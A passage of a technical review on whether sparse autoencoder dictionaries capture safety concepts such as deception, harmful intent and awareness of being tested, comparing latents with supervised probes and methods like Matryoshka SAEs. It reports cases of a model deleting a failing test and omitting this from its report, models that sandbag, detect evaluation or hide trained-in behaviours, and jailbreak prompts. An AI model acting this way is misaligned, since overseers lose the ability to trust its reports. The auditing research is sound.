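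These results are much more encouraging than those from the game, but too much differs between the two studies to say why. Anthropic chose latents by contrasting examples instead of by label, and studied coding tasks instead of a game. It also presents selected episodes, all from early versions, and doesn't report how often the latents missed a cover-up or fired on innocent work. Even with a 1% threshold for each latent, a set of latents can produce many false alarms. If 50 latents fired independently, at least one would exceed its threshold on about 39% of ordinary transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

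### Awareness of grading and testing

The same card reports a concept that the dictionary seems to have missed. The model had instructions to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention the deletion in its report. The verbal descriptions of its activations referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens, with phrases such as "grading will check this". A latent for knowingly breaking rules fired during the deletion, but the researchers found no latent for awareness of a grader.

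Anthropic suspects that the dictionary was too small to have learned one. That is plausible, and if so, this is a case from a real audit where the model represents a safety-relevant concept that the dictionary lacks. But the only evidence that the model represents the concept is the verbal descriptions, which Anthropic warns can include invented details. The prompt had also mentioned a reward for passing the tests, which might have steered the descriptions towards grading. Testing a probe for grader awareness on other tasks would help settle whether the dictionary missed the concept.

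Anthropic mostly used methods other than dictionary latents to detect awareness of being tested. In its automated audits of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of this awareness, usually without the model mentioning it, compared with about 0.3% in transcripts of ordinary coding work inside the company. Both figures come from the model's text and from verbal descriptions of its activations. A contrastive probe agreed only weakly with the descriptions.

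Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, which also uses verbal descriptions of activations, reports that on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations, there are signs that the model is aware of being tested. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 also reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. Awareness of being tested would therefore be a good concept for measuring coverage. Researchers could take transcripts in which several other methods agree that the model shows this awareness, and count how often a dictionary has a latent that separates them from real use.

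### Harmful topics and dishonest conduct

Researchers have made more systematic inventories of harmful topics. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, using only conversations about politics, pornography, violence and terrorism. To avoid labelling every latent in every dictionary, they looked for a way to predict which dictionary would have the most useful latents.

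They collected 10,000 texts on these subjects and had a language model rewrite each one without the sensitive concept, changing as little else as possible. For each latent, they measured the share of pairs in which it fired on the original but not on the rewrite. They compared dictionaries by how many latents exceeded 25%. This count was a better predictor than standard classification tests of how many safety latents they found after labelling.

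The results for dictionaries of 20,480 latents on one part of the middle layer were:

| Active latents per token | Reconstruction error | Safety latents found | Average label score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 | 0.38 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 | – |

The dictionary with the best reconstruction had no usable safety latents. The one with 200 active latents had the most, though their labels were the least accurate at predicting when they fire. The neighbouring settings were 20 and 500, so the best value could be far from 200. The comparison also doesn't show how much the choice of training text helped, because it varied the sparsity and where in the model the SAE was trained.

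Weng and colleagues describe 1,758 safety latents across five layers, of which 309 relate to pornography and the rest to politics, violence and terrorism. These totals don't measure coverage, because a latent needed precision above 75% but recall of only 20% to be included, so several latents may each represent a small part of the same topic. When the researchers asked the model about 20 pornographic websites, three of the latents responded well to most of them but barely fired for OnlyFans, which the model still confidently classified as adult content.

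The inventory has no section on dishonesty. Weng and colleagues name deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, as a subject for later work. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied models that score answers during training. They call the scarcity of safety data a key challenge, so they trained their SAE first on general text and then on safe and unsafe answers. Of the 32 safety latents they kept, the top-ranked one responds to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

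Harmful topics are therefore better documented than dishonest conduct, but nobody has shown that dictionaries cover harmful topics better. Both inventories used training text about harmful content and searched for latents that respond to it. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries had latents for both harmful topics and dishonesty, and the Mythos Preview dictionary had several for concealment and manipulation. A fair comparison would test one dictionary on harmful topics and kinds of dishonesty that are equally common in its training text.

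Such a comparison is harder for dishonesty because the text alone doesn't show whether a statement is a lie. Weng and colleagues could remove pornography or violence from a sentence by rewriting it, and a reader could check the result. "I am a Liberal" can't be made honest in this way, since its truth depends on which player says it. The examples need to record both what the model wrote and what it had reason to believe.

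Researchers could also use such examples to test whether lying is missing from a dictionary or only hard to find in it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) suggests that, for Gemma 2 27B, it is only hard to find. Classifiers that used many latents together detected deception about as well as classifiers that used the activations directly.

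## Harmful intent and lies: dictionary latents compared with supervised probes

A dictionary can hold the information needed to detect a concept without having a latent that an auditor would recognise as representing it. To test for each, researchers train several classifiers on the same labelled examples. One is a linear probe on the activation x, another is a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂, and others use only one or a few latents.

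If the probe on x succeeds and the probe on x̂ fails, the SAE has lost the information. If the probe on x̂ succeeds but no small set of latents does, the information is there but scattered. A probe with weights w computes the following from the reconstruction:

w · x̂ = z₁(w · d₁) + z₂(w · d₂) + … + constant

Each latent's contribution to the probe's score is its firing strength times its alignment with the probe. The score should come mainly from one latent if the concept has a dedicated one, and from many if the concept is scattered across latents.

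Most of these studies report AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### Harmful intent in user prompts

The best-known comparison is a 2025 post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They looked for harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their label described what the user wanted, not whether the model refused, so a harmful request still counted as harmful if it contained a jailbreak (text meant to get past the model's refusals) that worked.

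The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with ordinary ones from Alpaca. The team added four jailbreaks to harmful requests and made other harmful-looking texts innocuous, for example by asking the model only to count the words. A second test set of 3,850 prompts used other datasets, two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. Spotting dangerous words or a familiar jailbreak would not be enough to do well on this set.

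The team expected classifiers built on a few latents to cope best with the new prompts, because they have less room to pick up accidental cues. The opposite happened:

| Classifier | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Probe on reconstructions | about 0.002 lower | about 0.05 lower |
| About 20 latents | nearly perfect | clearly worse than the probe |
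| One latent | could not fit even the training data | worse than the probe, though close in some cases |

Most of the information survived reconstruction, so single latents did poorly mainly because the information is spread across many of them. Smith and colleagues take the drop of 0.05 on new prompts as a sign that the SAE discards relevant information. Part of the drop could also come from the probe, which may learn a direction that works for the training prompts but transfers badly. Training a probe on reconstructions of the new prompts would show how much information is lost.

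The original dictionaries were trained on web-style text in chat format but no real conversations. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap to the probe, which agrees with the earlier comparison of web text and chat logs for refusal. But adding the harmful prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference, and neither did resetting some latents to make room for new concepts. At least one of these changes should have helped if rarity in the training text were the whole problem. The fine-tuning was short and the measurements were noisy, so this is only moderate evidence against that explanation.

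The team offers several explanations. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts. If it does, the dictionary may lack some of those concepts or represent them imprecisely. The dictionary's latents for accidental cues may also be just as good as those for the real cues, so training a sparse classifier would not favor the real ones. The team guesses that several of these explanations are true.

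After this project, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. It says the probing result alone would not have led to this decision, and also cites other groups' negative results on steering and removing knowledge from models. It still uses SAEs as one tool among others.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment does not test whether a dictionary is complete. He argued that even with a perfect dictionary, a classifier limited to a few latents might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. This is a fair criticism of what the team concluded from the new prompts, but it does not explain why no single latent could fit the training data. One of the team replied that such a large gap means the SAE failed to find the right concept, either because harmful intent isn't a true concept in the model or because the SAE is bad. Only the second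 would be a training failure, and the experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

### What the probe may have learned

A probe learns whatever separates its examples. In an early version of the DeepMind data, all the questions were in the harmless set and the harmful set had only instructions. The team noticed this because one of the best latents responded to question marks, and cleaned the data before the final comparison.

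*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly probes for malicious prompts can fail. Its probes were over 98% accurate on familiar data but recognised only 0–43% of the harmful requests in two new datasets. They also classified 63–92% of harmless prompts as malicious when those prompts copied the structure of harmful ones, such as "How to make a bread" in place of "How to make a bomb". Rephrasing the same harmless content restored accuracy to 83–100%.

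The DeepMind probe's training data included harmful-looking text in harmless tasks, which probably helped it avoid this mistake. The scores also measure different things. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can drop sharply if all the scores shift on a new dataset, even when harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so such a shift doesn't change it.

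Even a probe that generalises well may detect information that the model does not use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B when the model was instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They ranked 16,384 latents by their alignment with the probe, and separately by how much small changes in each latent affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both lists.

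Removing 16 latents that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. So part of what a probe detects may have little effect on behaviour, and a dictionary with no latent for that part may not be missing anything the model uses.

### Whether harmful intent is a special case

The result for harmful intent may not hold for other concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) makes a much broader comparison on Gemma 2 9B, with 113 classification tasks that range from whether a tweet is happy to whether a headline appeared on the front page. Its SAE classifiers used 16 or 128 latents from dictionaries of up to a million.

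To imitate a practitioner's choice, they picked the best of five ordinary methods for each task on validation data, then picked again with the SAE classifiers included, and compared the two choices on test data. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier won the selection on 14 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. They then tried conditions in which they expected sparse, meaningful latents to help:

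| Condition | What changed | Effect of using SAE classifiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No gain over an ordinary probe |
| Distribution shift | Translated or otherwise altered test texts, 8 tasks | Often worse than an ordinary probe |

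For label noise and distribution shift, they compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression, because the validation data would have been misleading.

A latent that detects a concept almost perfectly on one distribution can fail on another. A single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations of the texts. It did not fire on the French phrase at all. Its automatic label was "mentions of living rooms", and someone who read only English examples would have had no reason to doubt it. Removing latents that a language model judged irrelevant improved transfer on this task by only 0.024, so accidental cues explain little of the drop.

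Labels also made some good latents hard to find. The best latent for recognising Italian subjects had an AUROC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so searching the labels for Italy would have missed it.

A dictionary can contain a concept and still detect it less accurately than a probe. On the same collection of tasks, Chanin found that the best single latent in a *Gemma Scope* dictionary for Gemma 2 2B was right 76% of the time on average, while classifiers using five latents were right 80% of the time. Many of these concepts therefore have a latent that is useful but unreliable. Probes also outperform latents on the synthetic data in *SynthSAEBench*, so the gap can arise even when the concepts are simple.

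Results from classifiers that use several latents need more caution, because these classifiers can do well even when the latents are poor. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs with partly random weights scored only 3–8% below fully trained ones when a classifier could use five latents. In Chanin's synthetic tests, classifiers with 16 latents were over 99% accurate for almost every SAE, although the average match between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The DeepMind team's success with about 20 latents on familiar prompts is therefore weak evidence that those latents represent the parts of harmful intent.

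### Lies of different kinds

For deception, the most direct comparison is the July 2026 study *Beyond Liars' Bench*. It trained classifiers on Gemma 2 27B's activations and on all 131,072 latents of a dictionary for the same layer. The training examples included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and the tests used four other kinds of lie. The researchers also trained a separate classifier on half of each test set and scored it on the other half, to estimate the best achievable result. The table gives the AUROC for activations first and for latents second:

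| Lie | Trained on other lies | Trained on the same kind of lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51, 0.46 | 0.77, 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to questions on hazardous subjects | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.61, 0.61 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35, 0.31 | 0.79, 0.76 |

In the middle column, latents do about as well as activations or slightly worse, but this is weak evidence about the dictionary. Except on the model's false claims about itself, neither classifier beat guessing by more than 0.01, so their scores are similar mainly because both failed. The last column is better evidence. Where activations allowed a good classifier, the latents allowed one almost as good, so the SAE had not discarded much of the information.

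However, these better classifiers used activations from an added question and answer rather than from the lie itself. The researchers added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" with the answer "No" already filled in. A model might represent its dishonesty more clearly when asked about it than while it is lying.

The paper also reports that latents helped some classifiers in the two tests with hazardous subjects, where the model lies under pressure from a harmful context. Latents raised AUROC by only 0.01, for two of seven classifiers on the wrong answers, and all seven did worse with latents on the denials of knowledge. One classifier's recall on those denials rose from 0.20 to 0.36, but the paper doesn't report how many honest answers it also flagged. Without significance tests, these results support at most rough parity. Parity may not hold for other kinds of deception, since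 Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE classifiers did.

A classifier using all 131,072 latents would succeed even if the representation of lying were spread over a thousand of them. It might also succeed with many randomly chosen latents, because enough random detectors preserve much of the information in an activation. Equal performance on this test is therefore consistent with the finding in *The Secret Agenda* that most latents labelled for deception did not activate while the model lied. Repeating the comparison with one latent, five latents and a randomised dictionary would show whether any readable latent for lying exists.

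Supervised probes also transfer poorly between kinds of lie. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B using role-played deception. Its AUROC was 0.87 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, 0.71 for reports that concealed it, and 0.61 for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained on those targets scored 0.87–0.95 using just 100 dimensions taken from the role-play data. Those dimensions contained the information needed, but training on role-play gave the first probe a direction that transferred poorly. An auditor who judges a dictionary against such a probe could miss the same lies with both.

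### A latent for one setting may miss another

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied the same problem with a concept that is easier to label: whether Gemma 2 represents whether a question can be answered from the information it has. They chose latents from a dictionary of about 131,000 using 2,000 passages with questions, only some of which could be answered from the passage. On further similar examples, the best latents were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%.

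They then tried other settings, including equations with an undefined variable and questions about the age of a person who might or might not be famous. Results varied widely for both methods. Some latents matched the probe on another set of passages, and some beat it on the age questions, where the probe did badly. Both methods did well on the equations at the later of the two layers tested.

In the earlier layer, the dictionary did contain good latents for the equations, the celebrities and a set of yes-or-no questions, but they were not the ones selected using the passages. Combining several latents improved accuracy on the original passages, but did no better on the other data than the best single latent. Heindrich and colleagues suspect that the training objective is partly responsible and that a complex concept like answerability undergoes feature splitting.

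Splitting is plausible, but the model may have no general feature for answerability, because recognising an undefined variable and failing to recognise a name are quite different tasks. The good latents for each setting were also found by searching the whole dictionary with that setting's own labels, and such a search will sometimes turn up a latent that does well by chance.

Either way, an auditor who looks for a deception latent with one set of examples, such as bluffs in a game, may find a latent for bluffing and miss a separate one for falsified reports, even if the dictionary has both. Searching with several kinds of lie would help, but only for the kinds the auditor thought to include.

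### Searching for concepts nobody has named

Peng and colleagues accept most of these negative results because they all concern concepts the researcher named beforehand. A reconstruction can't contain more information than the activation it copies, so a probe with good labels should usually outperform a dictionary. They argue for dictionaries as a way to discover unknown concepts.

They point to a study that used SAE latents to find which concepts predict how many people read a news headline. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as asking a language model directly. They also argue that unreliable latents do less damage here, because once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept without using the latent and catch mistakes that way.

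This works for concepts that the dictionary wrongly suggests, but not for concepts it misses. Suppose ten hidden tendencies affect a model's behaviour and the dictionary has recognisable latents for six. Perfect checking can confirm those six and rule out every false one, but it can't reveal the other four, and no probe can show that they are missing. Missing latents therefore do the most harm in the use that Peng and colleagues recommend.

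Some training failures harm discovery less than others. A latent that fires on only a fifth of a model's lies is a poor detector, but it could still prompt an auditor to look for lies. Absorption is therefore less serious for discovery than having no latent at all. Splitting may also be tolerable if someone notices that several narrow latents have something in common.

The successes so far don't show how well this works for rare behaviours. The DeepMind team found the imbalance in question marks through a latent. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found that the AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human-written ones with a space. These were real discoveries, but punctuation is very common in training text, and a dictionary is most likely to cover common concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues also found the full stops with an ordinary probe, by checking which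 tokens in general text it responded to most.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was correct in 35.5% of runs when the agent had ordinary chat access, and in 58.0% when it had a tool that generated many varied text openings and let the model continue them. Access to SAE latents gave little benefit for any type of model.

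This is the closest test so far of the discovery argument on safety-relevant behaviour, and the result is discouraging, but it doesn't show that the concepts were missing from the SAEs. The agent saw the strongest latents on 50 generic prompts, and those prompts may never have triggered a behaviour that appears only in certain contexts. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents sometimes ignored useful tools, failed to separate signal from noise, or guessed wrong despite good evidence. The SAEs came from an existing collection, whereas Wu and Che, who did recover planted objectives, trained a new SAE on what their shared dictionary had failed to reconstruct.

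The researchers know the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench*, so they could find out which of these problems was responsible. They could prompt each model to show its behaviour, train a probe to confirm that the behaviour is detectable in the activations, and check whether any latent fires at the same moments. That would show how many of the 14 behaviours the latents cover, when an auditor would not have known to look for them.

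Marks describes a further use that falls between known and unknown concepts, where people can name the concept but have no examples that isolate it. For example, if a model's beliefs match its user's throughout the available data, a probe trained on labels from that data can't learn whether the model is stating its own beliefs or the user's. A dictionary with separate latents for the two could reveal which the model is doing, and Marks expects more value from cases like this than from finding unanticipated problems. But hedging tends to merge concepts that usually occur together, so the dictionary may not have learned separate latents.

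## Experiments that change the training to recover missing concepts

If a training failure hides a concept, fixing the failure without changing the language model should make the concept appear. This is the most direct causal test of the failures described so far. The model's activations don't change, so whatever a new latent represents was already in them. A negative result is less informative, because the fix may have been too weak or the model may lack the concept.

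Some earlier experiments changed the training in this way. Mean-centring recovered biological concepts in a protein model, training on chat logs produced clearer refusal latents than training on web text, and a corrected gradient helped with rare synthetic features. Such tests need repeated runs with different seeds, because a single retrained dictionary could gain a concept by chance.

### Nested dictionaries

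Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective to prevent absorption. They introduced the Matryoshka SAE, whose nested dictionaries must each reconstruct the activation on their own. In their version for Gemma 2 2B, these are the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and all 65,536. The loss adds up the errors:

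loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

Here x̂₁ is the copy made by the smallest dictionary and x̂₅ the copy made by the whole one.

The earlier example, in which "starts with S" is present in 25% of inputs and "short" in 5%, shows why this helps. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the latent for "starts with S". On "short", the inner copy has a squared error of 1 if that latent fires, because it misses one feature, and 2 if the latent doesn't fire, because it misses both. Absorption therefore adds 0.05 to the average inner loss. With an L1 penalty on both dictionaries, it would also reduce the penalty by about 0.08λ, so full absorption raises the total loss when λ is below about 0.6, whereas in an ordinary SAE it lowers the loss however small λ is.

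Bussmann and colleagues first studied a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on the two names, because each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had latents for both names and also had a general female-words latent that fired on them.

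On Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 for first letters, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. It needed one latent per letter on average instead of three. But it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. As the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka scores mostly held steady or improved, while those of other types often fell. That matters for rare concepts, which need large dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues also report large gains on Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, but Chanin later recommended abandoning both tests.

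The protection works only if the general latent is in an earlier group than the specific ones. *HiPACE* (2026), a study of absorption, points out that this ordering requires an extra assumption. If the smallest dictionary has a single latent, that latent learns whichever direction best reconstructs the data, which may not be the direction of the general concept.

First letters are common, so their latents can easily end up in an early group. A latent for lying is more general than latents for particular kinds of lie, but lying is much rarer than any first letter. Its latent could therefore end up in the last group, which holds more than half the latents in the Gemma dictionary. If the latents for particular kinds of lie were in that group too, no inner dictionary would contain the general latent without them, and training would still favor absorption. Nobody seems to have checked which groups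 such latents end up in.

### Hedging in the inner dictionaries

Preventing absorption this way brings back feature hedging, because the inner dictionaries have too few latents. In the example, the single inner latent can reduce the inner dictionary's error by tilting towards "short". This tilt increases the outer dictionary's error whenever a word starts with S but isn't "short". How far the latent tilts therefore depends on how much weight each dictionary gets.

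Chanin and colleagues varied the weight on the inner dictionary in an SAE with one inner latent, trained on synthetic data with one general feature and three specific ones. At zero weight, the inner latent showed absorption. When the inner dictionary alone determined that latent, it showed hedging. At a weight of 0.25, the two distortions nearly cancelled, and the SAE learned the features almost perfectly.

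They then trained Matryoshka dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents. Each level's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger level's, and they trained ten dictionaries for each multiple. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the smallest level a weight of 0.32, did better on classification and splitting than an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE, and absorption stayed low. But they also show that a single multiple cannot always cancel both distortions, so a balance that suits first letters could be wrong for a rarer concept with more subtypes.

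Redundant latents also remain, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* starts from that problem.

### Penalising similar latents

Jin and colleagues tried to reduce absorption without nesting. Their method, C²R (cross-sample consistency regularisation), adds a penalty that looks at a whole batch of inputs instead of one input at a time. For each latent i, it computes

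Nᵢ = √(sum of the latent's squared firing strengths over the batch)

It then finds the latent j whose decoder direction is most similar to that of latent i, and adds a penalty proportional to

(cosine similarity)² × (Nᵢ + Nⱼ)

Negative similarities count as zero, so unrelated latents incur almost no penalty. The table applies this to 100 inputs from the same example, 20 with the parent alone and 5 with both features:

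| | Faithful | Absorbed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of firing strengths (L1) | 30 | 27.1 |
| N for the parent latent | 5 | 4.47 |
| N for the child latent | 2.24 | 3.16 |
| Sum of the two N | 7.24 | 7.63 |
| Squared cosine similarity | 0 | 0.5 |
| C²R penalty | 0 | 3.8 |

The L1 penalty favours the absorbed solution, and C²R favours the faithful one. Most of the difference comes from the similarity, which is zero in the faithful solution.

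Jin and colleagues prove that, under a certain condition, the sum of the two N values rises with absorption. In this example, the sum falls slightly until absorption is a third complete and then rises, so only the similarity term penalizes the first steps. The condition held for 88.1% of the 4,555 pairs of latents they checked in their trained dictionaries.

They compared C²R with Matryoshka SAEs and with OrtSAE, an earlier method that penalises similar decoder directions regardless of how often the latents fire. All the dictionaries had an L0 of 100. The table gives the absorption score for first letters:

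| Dictionary | Gemma 2 2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.007 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.003 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.002 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.003 |

The Gemma scores are averages over five seeds, so luck is unlikely to explain them. Matryoshka had the least absorption on two of the three models. Jin and colleagues prefer C²R because it doesn't harm reconstruction. They measured how much of Gemma's predictive performance remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, on a scale where 1 is perfect. C²R scored 0.963, BatchTopK 0.962 and Matryoshka 0.960. The gap is consistent but small, so an auditor who wants general concepts would lose little by choosing Matryoshka.

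Doubling C²R's penalty lowered absorption to 0.043 but lowered the prediction score to 0.952. About 0.9% of latents were dead, compared with 0.06% for BatchTopK. Jin and colleagues also warn that the penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar. Deception, secrecy and manipulation could well have similar directions, and an auditor would want separate features for each.

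### Adding text on a chosen subject

Changing the objective can do little to recover concepts that rarely appear in the SAE's training text, so researchers have changed the text instead. In September 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that even the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, with 34 million latents, had few latents specific to bioweapons. The most relevant latents responded more broadly to resources for making dangerous or illegal things. After the team added synthetic text about bioweapons to the SAE's training data, the most useful latents for recognising harmful prompts were specific to that subject.

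So the model's activations contained finer distinctions than the largest dictionary had captured. The team suggests this as a possible way to address incomplete coverage, since learning every feature might take more computation than training the model itself. But their informal report doesn't say how many latents they gained, whether a second run would find the same ones, or which latents about other subjects disappeared.

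*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus et al.) tested whether adding biology text to a dictionary's training data makes its latents better at detecting harmful prompts about biology. With the added text, classifiers built on latents improved on every test set except one labelled "human". On prompts translated into other languages or encoded, a classifier using latents from a dictionary trained on 90% biology text had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one using the model's activations directly. On the "human" set, activations did slightly better than latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, and Bricken and colleagues still call activations a strong baseline.

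These results are more encouraging than those of Smith and colleagues, who saw no significant gain from adding harmful prompts. Their short fine-tuning may fully explain the difference, but the target concepts also differ. Bioweapons are a subject with its own vocabulary, while harmful intent can occur in a request about anything. More examples may help an SAE learn the parts of a subject without helping it find a single latent for what a user wants.

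### Specialised SAEs for rare concepts

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) use a small sample of text on a subject to search a large collection for similar passages, then fine-tune an ordinary trained SAE on the passages they find. This requires only the sample, whereas writing synthetic text requires knowing the subject in some detail.

They compared several ways of searching. One matches keywords, and another, dense retrieval, compares numerical summaries of meaning. A third step can rerank the results by asking whether training on a passage would change the SAE's weights in the same direction as training on the sample:

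influence = (gradient of the loss on the passage) · (gradient of the loss on the sample)

For physics, they started with 9,200 tokens from scientific papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens of web text to fine-tune an SAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B. Dense retrieval worked better than keyword search, especially on physics text in a different format, and reranking helped only a little. Training repeatedly on the original 9,200 tokens made the SAE worse on the different format.

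To measure coverage, Muhamed and colleagues took the ten tokens that each latent most strongly pushes the model to write next, and counted how many tokens in physics papers appeared in at least one of these lists. The specialised dictionary covered more of the rare tokens than a dictionary fine-tuned on general web text. They found the same for toxic text. This is an indirect measure of concept coverage, because a latent that makes a rare word more likely doesn't necessarily detect the concept behind it.

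Their most practical test used a classifier that was meant to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so it mostly learned gender. They then used dictionaries for Pythia 70M to find the latents responsible for gender and deleted them. The specialised dictionaries came from 8 million tokens retrieved with just five biographies. The table shows accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession:

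| Dictionary | After deleting latents | After also retraining the classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of its latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Cut to an eighth, then specialised | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Without any deletion, the figure was 24.4%. The specialised dictionary had 908 active latents on these texts, compared with 602 for the general one, which fits the idea that it represents the subject in more detail. But retraining the classifier removed nearly all of the specialised dictionary's advantage.

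The researchers removed seven-eighths of the latents and then recovered most of what was lost through fine-tuning, but this does not establish that the choice of data caused the recovery. The cut dictionary they used for comparison had no further training. Its remaining latents had learned to work alongside the deleted ones, so fine-tuning on any text might have helped. A comparison with a version fine-tuned on random text would show how much of the recovery came from the choice of data.

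Muhamed and colleagues also changed the objective, to give more weight to inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. In place of the average loss over N inputs, they minimise

(1/t) × log((e^(tL₁) + e^(tL₂) + … + e^(tLₙ)) / N)

where L₁, L₂ and so on are the losses on single inputs and a larger t gives the worst ones more weight. Suppose 99 inputs have a loss of 1 and one unusual input has a loss of 5. In an ordinary average, the unusual input carries 1% of the weight in the gradient, but with t = 1 it carries about 36%.

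On physics text, this method captured more rare tokens, and automatic labels better predicted when the latents fired. The latents became broader, with higher recall but less precise control over single concepts. The method can't distinguish a rare concept from noise because both may produce a high loss.

### The price of targeting

All these ways of choosing data require the auditor to know what to look for. Five biographies were enough to find more biographies, but an auditor who hasn't thought of a behaviour has no examples to start from. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that a poor sample leads to a poor dictionary. An auditor who searched for deception using only examples of bluffing in games would probably retrieve more stories about games.

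Targeting also takes latents from other subjects. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries allow a rough estimate of how many concepts are affected, if their frequency threshold still holds when the mix of text changes. In a dictionary with a million living latents, a concept needs to appear about once in a million tokens to get a latent. Raising a subject from 0.1% to 10% of the text makes its concepts 100 times as common, so even those that appear once in 100 million tokens of ordinary text would get one. Concepts from other subjects become only about 10% rarer. If the subject makes up 90% of the text, as in the biology dictionary, other concepts would need to appear about once in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text to keep their latents.

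A moderate amount of added text should therefore do little harm, but it makes counts of latents misleading. A dictionary trained on safety text will have more safety latents whether or not the model represents safety concepts in unusual detail. We can learn little about the models by comparing these counts between two dictionaries unless both were trained on the same text. A better test would be to compare how well each dictionary detects the same labelled examples.

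More examples could also worsen absorption. If an auditor adds many kinds of lie to the training text, each kind may become common enough to get its own latent, and the general latent for lying could stop firing on those cases. The dictionary would then have more latents about lying but a less reliable general one. This follows from how absorption works, but none of these studies measured absorption in a dictionary trained on targeted data.

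An incomplete dictionary can affect a model's training as well as its audit. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a way to extend safety-training data by finding safety-relevant latents that the existing data never activates and writing examples that activate them. If the dictionary has no latent for a kind of deception, this procedure can't detect that the data lacks examples of it, and the model may get no extra training on it.

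### What the changed dictionaries were tested on

Researchers have tested most of these changes on concepts that are easy to label:

| Change in training | Concepts tested |
| --- | --- |
| Mean-centring | Biological concepts in a protein model |
| Matryoshka | First letters; professions, sentiment, language, code and news |
| C²R | First letters; attributes such as continent and gender |
| Added synthetic text | Bioweapons |
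| Specialised SAEs | Physics, toxicity, gender in biographies |
| Chat logs | Refusal, harmful intent |

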